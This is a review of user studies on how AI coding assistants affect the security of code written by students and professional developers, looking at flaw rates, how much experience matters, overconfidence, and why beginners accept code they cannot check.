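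For severe flaws in functions that compiled (the computer could translate them into a runnable program), the p-value was 0.04, so the researchers could reject the hypothesis that the assistant increased flaws by more than the margin. For functions that also passed the basic tests, it was 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The second result matters more for software in use, because people are more likely to publish code that passes its tests. Still, in both cases the average number of severe flaws per line was lower with the assistant, by up to 22%.

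Whether students with the assistant had more flaws or fewer depends on the measure, and the difference is small either way. They wrote longer programs, about 281 lines on average compared with 248 for students without it, and the extra lines lower their number of flaws per line. But they had 2.21 severe flaws per compiling function, compared with 2.09 for the other students.

The researchers also traced where the flaws in the assisted programs came from. The students had typed about 60% of the code themselves, and that code contained 63% of the flaws. Suggestions, whether unchanged or edited, made up 34% of the code and contained 36% of the flaws. Suggested code therefore had about as many flaws for its length as the students' own, which would explain why the assistant made so little difference. Students rarely corrected the flaws in suggestions, though. One student saw suggestions with the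 same memory error 69 times, accepted five of them and had four such errors in the final program.

Looking back in 2026, Sandoval warns against reading too much into the result. People make so many mistakes in C, with or without an assistant, that their errors may hide a difference between the groups. Sandoval thinks the result could be reversed for web applications, where injection and login flaws are the main danger.

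### A possible benefit on a harder task

In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) had 25 people each solve two problems in C, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. Nineteen were graduate students, and most had never used Copilot. One problem was to write a function that signs a user in, and the other was to write one that carries out a list of transactions from a file. The researchers told everyone to write secure code and allowed an hour for each problem.

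The researchers checked each program for 11 or 12 possible flaws, depending on the problem, and scored it from 0 (all present) to 100 (none present). On the sign-in problem, the median score was about 82 both with and without Copilot. On the transactions problem, which took people longer, the median was 54 with Copilot and 42 without.

The average scores on the harder problem, 57 and 50, differ by less than one flaw per program, since each flaw is worth more than 8 points. Only 18 people produced a usable answer to this problem, and the p-value was 0.36, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Of the 17 people who solved both problems, eight scored higher with Copilot and nine scored higher without it.

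Asare and colleagues suggest that people who struggle with a hard problem stop thinking about security and settle for any solution, while Copilot's suggestions stay as secure as they are on easier problems. Participants did edit slightly fewer of the suggestions they had accepted on the harder problem (17%, compared with 22% on the easier one). This explanation could matter for beginners, who find almost every problem hard, but it needs testing in a larger experiment.

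### Twice as many working programs, all of them insecure

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent assistant, Copilot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 44 professional developers hired through a freelancing site. Each developer did two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without any AI tool. The researchers varied the order and told everyone that they would judge the code on both correctness and security.

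In the easier task, the developers had to open an encrypted connection to a server. All 44 succeeded, and Copilot cut the average time from 26 minutes to 14. In the harder task, they had to write a program that counted the unread messages in a user's Gmail account using OAuth, a system that lets an app read someone's data on another service without learning their password. Of the 22 developers without Copilot, 10 got it working, compared with 20 of the 22 with Copilot, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23.

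None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, every developer forgot to check that the server's certificate matched the intended server's name, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could pose as that server. In the Gmail task, every program lacked both a random value that ties Google's reply to the user's request and a safeguard against an attacker who intercepts the login code.

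Some flaws were slightly less common with Copilot. Two developers without it wrote programs that trusted any certificate, compared with one who had it. Two without it sent login data over an unencrypted connection, compared with none who had it. These differences are too small to mean much. When later asked to review the code, Copilot repaired some of the flaws, but few developers asked for a review themselves.

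A flaw rate of 100% in both groups does not show that Copilot is harmless, because the rate could not have gone any higher. The experiment does, however, put real figures on the difference between the flaw rate and the number of flawed programs. That number is the product of three quantities:

working insecure programs = people who try × share who get it working × share of working programs with a flaw

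| | People who try | Share who get it working | Share of working programs with a flaw | Working insecure programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Copilot | 22 | 45% | 100% | 10 |
| With Copilot | 22 | 91% | 100% | 20 |

Copilot doubled the number of working insecure programs from 10 to 20 without making any program less secure. The number would have stayed at 10 only if Copilot had made half of the 20 working programs secure. The 12 developers who failed without Copilot wrote programs that could not open any mailbox, so their security mistakes exposed no messages.

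The two-hour limit probably exaggerates this effect for professionals, since some of those 12 would have finished with more time, while a beginner may give up. The shorter working time makes the real effect larger, because someone who needs 23 minutes instead of 62 can write more programs in a day.

For the shopping lists, students with the assistant completed 204 functions that compiled, 47% more than the 139 completed by the others. The number of severe flaws per function was 6% higher with the assistant, so the total was 56% higher, at 451 compared with 290. Flaws per line were slightly lower, so by that measure alone the assistant would appear to have slightly improved security.

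### Does an assistant make people overconfident?

Perry and colleagues asked participants after each task how secure they thought their answer was. On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers more secure on average than people without it did, even though their answers were usually less secure. Some said they trusted the assistant because they lacked knowledge themselves. One, who described their JavaScript as very weak, said, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did."

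People who wrote secure answers trusted the assistant less. On the file task, their average trust rating was 1.5, compared with 4.0 among people whose answers were insecure. On the signing task, the ratings were 1.0 and 3.53, but the 1.0 came from the only person with the assistant who signed messages securely.

The other experiments had less consistent results. Asare and colleagues found that people were more confident about the harder problem when they had Copilot, but their code was also slightly more secure, so the extra confidence may have been reasonable. In Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, 77% of the developers with Copilot believed they had solved the Gmail task securely, compared with 64% without it. For the connection task, the percentages were reversed, with 64% for developers with Copilot and 77% for those without.

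All of those programs were insecure, so most developers were overconfident whether or not they had help. Perry and colleagues' results suggest that an assistant can add to this overconfidence, but programmers can also trust seriously flawed code without one.

### Why do the experiments disagree?

Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, blame many of the conflicting findings in this field on inconsistent methods. Their recommendations include checking that a program works before judging its security. Asare and colleagues did this, while Perry and colleagues graded broken programs too. Among the correct encryption programs in Perry and colleagues' study, 12 of the 22 written with the assistant were insecure, compared with one of the 11 written without it. This makes the assistant look worse than the figures for all answers do.

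The programming language does not seem to explain the disagreement. Perry and colleagues found signs of harm in Python and JavaScript but not in C, the language that students used in the studies by Sandoval and colleagues and by Asare and colleagues. But Perry and colleagues' C task shows little about assistance in C, because the assistant often answered it in JavaScript or Go and none of the participants copied its output. Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect on security in Java, and Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, found none among 159 developers who wrote a small web application in Python with or without Google's Gemini. The Python result also counts against Sandoval and colleagues' suggestion that a web task could reverse the answer, at least for people who can already program.

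The kind of decision a task requires may matter more than the programming language. Perry and colleagues asked directly for encryption or a signature, and security depended largely on which library or method people chose. People without an assistant had to look this up and might read a warning as they did, a search that those with an assistant could skip. On the file task, some people without the assistant learned the right check from the web. In C, by contrast, most flaws were checks that students forgot with or without help. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by giving the same people both kinds of task.

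Task difficulty alone explains less. More than half of the developers failed the Gmail task without help, so if assistants improved security on hard problems, this task should have shown it. Copilot helped developers finish, but their programs still lacked the same safeguards. A study can also miss harm if its security requirements are so difficult that nobody meets them unaided, because there are then no secure programs for an assistant to make worse.

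The use of older models does not explain the disagreement either. Sandoval and colleagues tested the weakest model and found no measurable harm, while Perry and colleagues tested a stronger model from the same family and found worse results. These experiments also differed in almost everything else, including how the assistant appeared on the screen. A fair test would give similar people different models for the same task. Jost and colleagues came close to this with the free and paid versions of Gemini and found no significant difference in security.

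Instructions about security are also unlikely to have made the difference. Perry and colleagues called the problems security-related, and Asare, Mousavi, Jost and their colleagues all asked for secure code or said they would assess its security. Sandoval and colleagues described their study as a test of how the model affects code writing, yet found no harm.

Telling people that security matters also seems to have little effect on their prompts. Only 1% of the prompts in Perry and colleagues' experiment mentioned security or safety. In Mousavi and colleagues' study, two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security in their prompts, and five others copied a security phrase from the task description.

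Small samples probably account for much of the disagreement. Perry and colleagues' pooled result is compatible with serious harm and, just barely, with none. Asare and colleagues had too few people to detect anything but a very large effect. Jost and colleagues planned their experiment to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. Together, the experiments make it unlikely that these assistants greatly increased flaw rates on every kind of task, but the assistants could still have caused real harm on some. None of the experiments gives good evidence that an assistant makes code more secure.

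### No trial of 2026 models or agents

No published experiment seems to compare people using a 2026 model or a coding agent with people working without AI. The newest model in the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues was GPT-4o, which is several generations old. Andročec tested agents in 2026, but compared prompts and had no human programmers write code.

In the closest study, *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 14 professional engineers work with Gemini CLI, a coding agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the engineers mentioned security in their first request to the agent, although the researchers had just interviewed them about it. Only two went on to find security problems that the task had not pointed out. One of them noticed that the agent's code let the sender of a request choose whose profile to change, so any user could edit anyone else's.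 Because nobody did the tasks without the agent, the study can't show whether the engineers would have been more careful on their own.

Such trials are also becoming harder to run. Jost and colleagues excluded seven people who used AI after being told not to, and Mousavi and colleagues excluded five for rule violations such as suspected AI use.

Current agents differ from the tested assistants in ways that could raise or lower the rate of security flaws. In Endor Labs' benchmark, a larger share of working code is secure than early in 2026, which should lower the rate. But an agent writes far more of the program than Copilot did, so its user has fewer chances to notice a mistake.

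| Experiment | People | Assistant | Task | What participants heard about security | Result with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | codex-davinci-002 | Five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | The problems were "security-related" | Less secure on four of five tasks; pooled p = 0.056 |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58, almost all students | code-cushman-001 | Shopping list in C | The study was about the model's effect on code writing | Severe flaws per line no more than 10% higher (p = 0.04 for code that compiled, 0.06 for code that passed tests) |
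| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly graduate students | GitHub Copilot | Sign-in and transactions in C | Write secure code | No significant difference; higher scores on the harder task |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot with GPT-4o | Encrypted connection and Gmail access in Java | Researchers would judge security | No fully secure program with or without it; working Gmail programs rose from 10 of 22 to 20 of 22 |
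| Jost and colleagues | 159 developers, mostly freelancers | Gemini, free or paid | Web application in Python | Pay attention to security | No significant difference |

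## Are beginners affected more than experienced programmers?

No published experiment has shown that a coding assistant does more harm to beginners' code than to experienced programmers' code. The closest evidence, from a study of freelancers who built a small web application, weakly suggests the opposite. Less experienced participants wrote less secure code, but their code might have been just as insecure without the assistant.

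### How to test who is affected more

When the effect of one thing depends on another, statisticians call this an interaction. To test whether an assistant's effect depends on experience, researchers need four groups: beginners with and without the assistant, and experienced programmers with and without it. They can then fit this equation to the results:

flaw rate = b₀ + b₁A + b₂N + b₃(A × N)

A is 1 for people with the assistant and 0 for everyone else, and N is 1 for novices and 0 for experienced programmers. The product A × N is therefore 1 only for novices with the assistant. Take the earlier hypothetical example, in which the assistant raises the flaw rate from 60% to 65% among novices and from 30% to 45% among experienced programmers. The coefficients are then:

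| Coefficient | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Flaw rate of experienced programmers without the assistant | 30% |
| b₁ | Change that the assistant makes for experienced programmers | +15 points |
| b₂ | Gap between novices and experienced programmers when neither has the assistant | +30 points |
| b₃ | Extra change that the assistant makes for novices | −10 points |

The coefficient b₃ measures how much more the assistant raises the flaw rate for novices than for experienced programmers. Here it is negative, so the increase is smaller for novices, even though novices with the assistant have the highest flaw rate of the four groups (30 + 15 + 30 − 10 = 65%).

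Many researchers "control for" experience, usually by including b₂ but leaving out b₃. This makes the comparison fairer if one group contains more novices, but it also makes the model estimate a single effect of the assistant for everyone. With four groups of equal size, that estimate would be 10 points, which is too high for the novices and too low for the experienced programmers. Perry and colleagues adjusted for experience this way, so their regression cannot show whether the assistant did more harm to beginners' code.

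The answer can also depend on how researchers measure the change. Most use logistic regression, which works with odds (the chance of a flaw divided by the chance of no flaw). Suppose an assistant raises the flaw rate from 10% to 20% among experienced programmers and from 50% to 69% among novices. The odds rise by a factor of about 2.25 in both groups, so a logistic regression would find almost no difference in the assistant's effect. Yet the assistant would add 19 flawed programs per 100 written by novices, compared with 10 per 100 written by experienced programmers. Percentage points are the better measure for estimating how many flaws reach users.

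Interactions are also hard to detect. An overall effect is the difference between two averages, while an interaction is the difference between two such differences, each calculated from only half the participants. With equal groups, this doubles the margin of error, and offsetting that takes four times as many participants. An experiment that needs 159 people to detect an overall effect would need about 640 to detect an equally large difference between the effects on novices and on experienced programmers.

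### A web application with and without Gemini

Jost and colleagues hired 159 people through the freelancing site Upwork. Each received $60 and had two days to build part of a website where users keep a list of links. They wrote the code for registering, logging in, and adding and deleting links, using Flask, a Python framework for web applications. A third of them could not use AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. In a pilot, one person had dropped out on learning that they would be in the group without AI, so the researchers told participants in the main study only that it was about programming with Flask.

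Two researchers read the programs and scored only the 138 that worked. A program could earn one point for storing passwords securely and one for avoiding each of four flaws: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, cross-site request forgery and poor input validation. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request that the user never intended. An example of poor input validation is accepting any text as a web address.

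| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 47 | 41 | 50 |
| Mean security score out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |

The typical program had about three of the five weaknesses, with or without Gemini. The three groups did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.077). Paid Gemini looked better than no AI before the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.025), but not after (p = 0.065). Most of the apparent gain came from password storage. Almost nobody prevented cross-site request forgery, and only four participants mentioned taking any measures against it.

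Programming experience was associated with higher scores, but the paper gives two sizes for this effect. According to one sentence in the text, each additional standard deviation of experience, about five years, multiplied the odds of earning a point by 1.43. The results table and a later sentence in the same paragraph give a factor of 1.23, or a 23% increase. For someone with an average score of about 2 out of 5, a factor of 1.23 adds roughly a quarter of a point and a factor of 1.43 a little under half a point. With either figure, five more years of experience would still leave the typical program with two or three weaknesses.

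Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini cannot fully replace programming experience. That may be true, but their regression doesn't test it. It estimates a single effect of experience across all three groups, so it can't show whether experience still helped the people who had Gemini. Their results could even support a more favourable view of the tool, since paid Gemini multiplied the odds by 1.54, about as much as ten more years of experience (two standard deviations). Both estimates are too uncertain to take this comparison literally, but it does not suggest that experience matters more than Gemini.

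### Did people without security experience gain more?

The paper also splits the scores by whether people reported any security experience, such as a course or work on a secure application, which allows a rough interaction test.

| | No AI | Paid Gemini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security experience | 1.80 (20 people) | 2.68 (19 people) | +0.88 |
| Some security experience | 1.81 (27 people) | 2.00 (31 people) | +0.19 |

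People without security experience scored 0.88 points higher with paid Gemini than without AI, while those with security experience scored 0.19 points higher. The interaction is the difference between these two figures, 0.69 points. If it is real, the assistant helped people without security experience more.

The published variances give a 95% confidence interval for this gap of roughly −0.25 to 1.63, so the data are compatible with a large extra benefit, no extra benefit, or a small disadvantage. The result depends heavily on the 19 people without security experience who had the paid version of Gemini. They earned 51 points in total, and the gap would have disappeared if they had earned 38.

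The separate rows do not show that the effects differ between the groups, even though the effect is clear in one and unclear in the other. The 0.88 has a confidence interval of about 0.12 to 1.64, which excludes zero, while the interval for the 0.19 includes it. There is also little sign of a difference in the results for the free version of Gemini, which was associated with 0.32 more points among people without security experience and 0.23 more among those with it.

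Less knowledgeable people might plausibly gain more from an assistant. Someone who would otherwise have stored passwords badly benefits when it suggests a proper method, even if they accept the suggestion uncritically. One participant trusted Gemini's code because they knew too little about security to tell whether it was insecure. Such trust would do harm when the suggestion is bad, and another participant reported that Gemini's first answers stored passwords as plain text.

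The exclusions could also have distorted the result, because the people left in the three groups may not be comparable even if the groups were similar to begin with. Of the 189 people who finished the task, the researchers removed seven from the group without AI for using it anyway, and 14 from the free group and nine from the paid group for using a different AI tool or none. If some of these people switched because Gemini's answers were poor, removing them makes Gemini look better. The researchers then left out programs that didn't work, which removed 12 people from the free group but only three from the paid group.

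People without security experience may still be experienced programmers. Everyone in the study had at least a year of development experience, half had five years or more, and all listed Python as a skill. Someone who has programmed for ten years but never taken a security course belongs in the top row of the table. The study's measure of security experience may not capture skill very well either, since people who reported some scored slightly lower overall than people who reported none (1.95 versus 2.20).

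### Who copies the code, and who checks it?

Perry and colleagues found signs of harm from an older assistant. They also recorded how often people copied its output into their own programs, and compared participants with and without security experience.

| Task | Output copied by people without security experience | Output copied by people with security experience |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 22.4% | 9.2% |
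| Sign a message | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Open files from one folder only | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Add a row to a database | 25.3% | 6.7% |
| Turn a number into text | 0% | 0% |

People without security experience copied from the AI assistant more than twice as much as those with it on the encryption task, and almost four times as much on the database task. The other three tasks showed little or no difference. Copying is a reasonable sign of reliance, especially as 87% of the secure answers differed considerably from anything the assistant had written. But the copying rates are percentages of outputs, not of people, so a few participants who asked many questions could have skewed them. Perry and colleagues say they would need a larger sample to study how a person's background affects the result.

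Even if beginners do copy more, this doesn't tell us whether their flaw rate rises more. If people copy without choosing between good and bad code, the effect on the flaw rate for each piece of code is

change in flaw rate = share copied × (flaw rate of the assistant's code − flaw rate of the person's own code)

Suppose a beginner copies 25% of their code and makes a flaw in 50% of the pieces they write alone, while an experienced programmer copies 10% and makes a flaw in 20%. The effect on each of them then depends on the quality of the assistant's code:

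| Flaw rate of the assistant's code | Beginner | Experienced programmer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +7.5 points | +6 points |
| 60% | +2.5 points | +4 points |
| 40% | −2.5 points | +2 points |

The worst assistant harms the beginner more. Copying from the best one makes the beginner's code more secure and the experienced programmer's code slightly less secure. The numbers are invented, and in reality experienced programmers probably reject more of the bad suggestions, but the example shows how the answer could change as models improve. Better models might also help explain why Perry and colleagues' results raise concern about inexperienced users while Jost and colleagues' results, which come from the much newer Gemini, hint at a benefit. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

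Differences in checking could still leave beginners worse off. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who build software by vibe coding. A third had no training in programming, a third had completed tutorials, coursework or small projects, and a third were professionals. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked AI-written code before using it. Only people with no training said they never checked it. The untrained group was also the most likely to give up on fixing a problem because they could not understand the code.

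However, all three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality and were about equally likely to say they ran it without checking it first. Practice seemed to matter more, as people who spent more hours a week coding without AI checked more often. After Fawzy and colleagues accounted for this and for how much and how long people had used AI for coding, the differences between the three groups were no longer significant.

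These answers are self-reported, and the questions were about quality in general, not security. Fawzy and colleagues also point out that no study has directly measured how the gap between people's confidence and the quality of their AI-assisted code varies with experience.

### Engineers early in their careers

Among working programmers, a few more years of experience may make little difference to how careful they are about security. Bappy and colleagues watched 15 engineers with one to five years of experience use a coding agent. They grouped the engineers by whether they had started work before 2022, in 2022–2023, or later, to see whether those who learned the job without AI were more careful. Neither this grouping nor seniority reliably predicted which engineers were more careful.

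Of the two engineers who found security problems not mentioned in their task, one had about a year and a half of experience and the other had three years. The second found further problems by asking the agent whether any security concerns remained. Bappy and colleagues think specific security knowledge and the habit of asking such questions matter more than years on the job.

This idea is sensible, but two successes are too few to rule out an effect of experience. One of the successful engineers was among the six who had started before 2022, the other was among the four who had started in 2022–2023, and none of the four newest engineers succeeded. If experience made no difference, there would still be about a 49% chance that both successes would fall outside the newest group. Participants also chose their own tasks, so they did not all have the same flaws to find.

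The experiment by Mousavi and colleagues could not show whether Copilot's effect on flaw rates depended on experience, because no developer at any level wrote a fully secure program. More experienced developers were more likely to get the Gmail task working. This suggests that the least experienced developers had the most to gain from Copilot's help in finishing it, and many of the additional insecure programs may have come from them. The paper doesn't split the results in a way that would confirm this.

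The two developers who asked Copilot about security both rated their familiarity with the subject as high or very high. One asked it to act as a security expert, but the code it first produced still accepted any certificate. Copilot corrected the mistake when the developer asked it to check its work. A beginner may not know that a second request is necessary, but two people are too few to show how common such requests are at different levels of experience.

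Asare and colleagues studied 14 participants with one to five years of experience and 11 with more, but they compared only results with and without Copilot, not results by experience. Research on other kinds of programming doesn't settle the question. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), a paper about data science, describes earlier findings as mixed. Experienced programmers benefited more from AI in some studies, experience made no significant difference in others, and AI made experts perform worse in at least one.

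### Bootcamp graduates and people who cannot program

No published study seems to have measured how often bootcamp graduates write security flaws, with or without an AI assistant. Researchers have paid little attention to junior developers in general. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a qualitative study of how AI affects their learning and independence, notes that few studies of its kind follow interns and junior developers at work. Earlier researchers mostly recruited students or established professionals.

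A recent graduate probably writes less secure code than a colleague with ten years' experience, since scores rose with experience among the freelancers Jost and colleagues studied. A graduate whose course left out security may also copy more of an assistant's code on some tasks, as participants without security experience did in Perry and colleagues' study. But neither study shows whether an assistant would make a graduate's code more or less secure.

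The students and freelancers in these experiments are also an imperfect match for bootcamp graduates. The students in Perry and colleagues' study attended large universities, where many had access to security classes, and most of the freelancers in Jost and colleagues' study had a university degree. A bootcamp graduate may know less theory than the students and have less practice than the freelancers. The experiments also leave out the code review that a graduate's work usually gets at a company.

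The experiments excluded people who cannot program. Perry and colleagues turned away anyone who could not read a simple loop, and Mousavi and colleagues required at least a year of Java. If such people were included, one of the four groups in the interaction test, the novices without an assistant, would produce almost no working programs, because most of them could not complete the task. For these novices, it makes more sense to measure how many of their published applications contain flaws.

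## Why do beginners accept code they cannot check?

Many beginners say they distrust AI-written code and then use it unchanged. *Aware but Unprepared* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in an undergraduate security class. The researchers asked students how much they trusted such code, then gave them two short Python tasks and an assistant set up to suggest insecure code. The tasks did not mention security, and students could change or reject anything the assistant wrote.

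The 61 students in the analysis knew more than most beginners. All had programmed for at least two years and had used AI tools for programming. Fifty-one had completed security coursework and nine were taking it. Thirty-one said they distrusted the security of AI-written code, 19 were neutral and 11 trusted it.

### Two insecure suggestions

In one task, students had to encrypt and decrypt text with AES, a standard cipher. The assistant suggested ECB mode, which encrypts each 16-byte block separately, so identical blocks of text produce identical encrypted blocks. If a clinic encrypted its test results this way, an intruder could see which patients had the same result, even without being able to read the results.

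The other task was to run a Linux command from a Python program. The assistant suggested code with the setting `shell=True`, which passes the whole text to the system's command shell. A simplified version looks like this:

```python
subprocess.run("ls " + folder, shell=True)
```

Someone who enters `photos` gets a list of the files in that folder. If they enter `photos; cat .env`, they also get the passwords in the `.env` file, because the shell runs the text after the semicolon as a new command. Programmers call this command injection.

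Of the 61 students, 58 submitted the insecure encryption and 60 submitted the insecure command. Students who said they distrusted the code were almost as likely to submit the insecure encryption (28 of 31) as the others (all 30). Park and colleagues suggest that scepticism may be a useful first step, because the three students who avoided the insecure encryption had all expressed distrust. That is plausible, but even if distrust had no effect, there would be about a 12% chance that all three came from the distrustful group.

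Two of those three students had asked the assistant for a more secure mode by name, so they had to know about modes before seeing any code. The third received the insecure suggestion and replaced it, and was the only one to remove `shell=True`.

### What the classroom test leaves open

The researchers had set up the assistant to suggest insecure code, so the test measures how often students accept a flaw when offered one, not how often an ordinary assistant would lead them to submit one. If an assistant suggested this kind of flaw in 40% of cases, for example, and students accepted it 95% of the time, about 38% of their programs would contain it.

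The study also had no comparison group, and some students might have chosen ECB mode without help. The researchers counted a suggestion as accepted whenever the final code contained the flaw, regardless of who wrote it. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, more than half of the people without an assistant also failed to encrypt text securely.

No students worked with an assistant that suggested secure code. They might have accepted nearly all of that too, so the test can't show whether they could tell secure code from flawed code. The exercises also had no real users, and `shell=True` is dangerous only if an untrusted person can supply part of the command. Some students may have accepted code that they would have checked before publishing an app, though nothing in the results shows this.

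A person who catches a flaw has to look for security problems, recognise the flaw and then do something about it:

chance of catching a flaw = chance of looking × chance of recognising it × chance of acting

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student looks for security problems 20% of the time, recognises 30% of the flaws they look at and fixes 90% of those. They would fix about 5% of all flaws. Doubling their ability to recognise flaws would raise this only to about 11%, because they would still not look at most of the code. A class could therefore learn about security and still submit most of the flaws. Park and colleagues deliberately tested whether students would look without being told to, so their study does not show whether the same students could have found the flaws if asked.

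### Code that runs, from a tool that is usually right

One possible reason beginners don't check code is that they assume working code is secure. Only two of the 61 students gave this reason for trusting the code's security, but many others may act as if they believed it. Of the 19 neutral students, 16 had no clear opinion about security, either because they had not thought about it during their assignments or because they lacked experience with it. They probably considered a program finished once it ran.

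Professionals can also have this habit. One engineer in the study by Bappy and colleagues warned that AI-written code "can look correct but still be insecure", but was not one of the two who found a security problem the task had not pointed out. Another called testing "the main thing for AI stuff". Testing helps find ordinary bugs, but both of the insecure programs in Park and colleagues' class would have passed a test with ordinary inputs.

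Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when there is reason to doubt it, may add to the problem. Bappy and colleagues cite earlier research in which the bias grew stronger as a tool performed better on average, because people found its rare failures harder to notice. The engineers they studied trusted routine template code and security-critical code about equally. Surikov cites a report that developers skip critical review because they over-trust AI-written code.

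Beginners may come to trust an AI assistant too much because they see only some of its mistakes. For example, a beginner might accept 100 pieces of code, of which ten crash and another five work but contain a security flaw. The beginner would notice the crashes but not the flaws. If a better model reduced the crashes to two, the assistant would seem far more reliable, even if it still produced five flaws.

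This explanation fits the evidence, but the studies do not separate it from other explanations. To do that, researchers would have to vary an assistant's accuracy and see whether people check its code less when it is more accurate.

### Too little knowledge to form a doubt

A beginner may also see nothing wrong with the code because they do not understand it. Prather, Reeves and colleagues observed this with an earlier generation of tools in *The Widening Gap* (2024). They had 21 students in a first programming course write a C++ program that reads a series of numbers and reports whether more are positive or negative. The students could use GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and the researchers tracked their eye movements and asked them to think aloud.

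All but one student finished within the 35-minute limit, even though their understanding varied widely. One student copied a solution from ChatGPT that contained a loop, then asked the researcher, "How does a loop stop?" The student got more help from ChatGPT, and the program then passed every test. A student who doesn't know how a loop ends is unlikely to consider whether the code handles hostile input.

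Another student struggled, copied from ChatGPT's complete solution, and then said it had helped "validate my initial problem solving". Prather and colleagues call this an illusion of competence. The illusion developed even though the teacher had often shown the class misleading or wrong answers from both tools.

The struggling students also seemed to accept more of Copilot's suggestions. The paper gives average acceptance rates of 34.1% for students who had difficulties, such as misunderstanding the problem, and 24.5% for the rest. These averages appear to include one student in the wrong group, who had five difficulties and failed to finish. The averages calculated from the individual results are 32.5% and 25.1%. With only 21 students, that gap could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.14).

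Missing knowledge is a weaker explanation for Park and colleagues' students, nearly all of whom had studied security, though a general security course may not have taught them about cipher modes or `shell=True`. It is weaker still for the engineers in Bappy and colleagues' study, who left security out of their first requests even when they had just described the relevant risks in an interview. People can know about a danger and not think of it while they are trying to get a feature to work.

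### Deadlines and a project nobody understands

Time pressure can make people accept code they know they should check. Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) describe this best in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, a study of 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada. The students spent a semester designing and building a web application in teams, and their teachers encouraged them to use AI. The researchers surveyed them three times and held discussions with eight of the teams at the end.

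Many students had never used the project's main technologies, and some felt they had too little time to learn them. One said the main reason for asking AI instead of a teammate or teacher was "a huge time constraint". AI worked well at first because it could set up a basic application quickly. Later, students had to fix bugs in code they did not understand, so they asked AI for more help and got more code they did not understand. One student described fixing an error, getting a new one and not knowing whether the project was any closer to working.

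Some students knew they were taking a risk. When the moderator asked what they did with AI output they could not check, one said they would try to keep going and another said, "Cross your fingers." Four others nodded. Another student admitted that they probably didn't notice how often the AI was wrong. Students tended to say they had made the important design decisions themselves, but one described asking AI which files the server side of the application needed and what to put in them, which determines much of the design.

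Other students kept or regained control of their projects. They learned more about the technologies, asked for small changes they could test, edited the AI's plans before it wrote any code, and had it explain the code afterwards. Some felt that looser deadlines and a class on working with AI, both introduced halfway through the course, had helped them do this. Because these changes came together, and the teams mostly reworked existing code in the second half, the study can't show which change helped.

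Cassee and colleagues don't estimate how many students gave up their judgement, and they left out teams that had serious conflicts or members who had not contributed. But they report that their multiple-choice survey questions did not detect the problem, which only became visible when students described it in their own words in the discussions.

Working engineers report similar pressure. One told Bappy and colleagues that executives were pushing AI without understanding its risks. Another said, "I become lazy with AI tools," which suggests that people may stop checking even without a deadline because checking takes effort. To measure the effect of time pressure, researchers would need to give similar people the same flawed code and vary how long they have to review it.

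### Confident answers

AI assistants usually explain their code fluently, and the explanations sound much the same whether the code is right or wrong. A student in Cassee and colleagues' study called AI an "intelligent gaslighter", and an engineer in Bappy and colleagues' study said that it "says garbage very confidently". The engineer described AI referring to parts of a project that did not exist, and discovered this by looking in the project, which a beginner may not know how to do.

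An AI suggestion can even make a beginner doubt a correct idea. One student in Prather and colleagues' study was on the right track, but was confused when Copilot suggested something different and assumed that Copilot must be right. Copilot had given no explanation, so the student was relying on the suggestion alone. ChatGPT later confirmed the student's original idea.

The evidence that explanations themselves cause over-reliance is weak. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, people with an assistant rated their answers as more secure, but this could have come from the code, the explanations or simply having help. Some of the learning experiments below suggest that explanations can also help people understand code.

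### Does trust become more accurate with use?

If beginners learned from an assistant's mistakes, their trust would gradually match the quality of its code. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) followed 71 advanced computer science students as they learned to use GitHub Copilot. About half had never used it. In an 80-minute class, the teacher explained how Copilot works and showed good and bad answers. The students then spent ten days adding a feature to a code editor with about 23,500 lines.

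| Change that students reported | Trust rose | No change | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the class | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| After the ten-day project | 39% | 24% | 37% |

More students lost trust in Copilot after the project than after the class. Of the 26 whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code and 54% said a competent programmer had to do part of the work. Some had to find the right file themselves or work out why the feature failed in unusual cases. Of the 28 whose trust rose, 57% mentioned correct code.

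On a scale from 1 to 5, students' average agreement with a statement of overall trust in Copilot rose only slightly, from 2.96 before the class to 3.15 after the project. They became much more confident that they could predict Copilot's behaviour, with agreement rising from 2.59 to 3.58 after the class. But on average, they still disagreed that they believed its output without being certain it was correct (2.42 at the start and 2.55 at the end).

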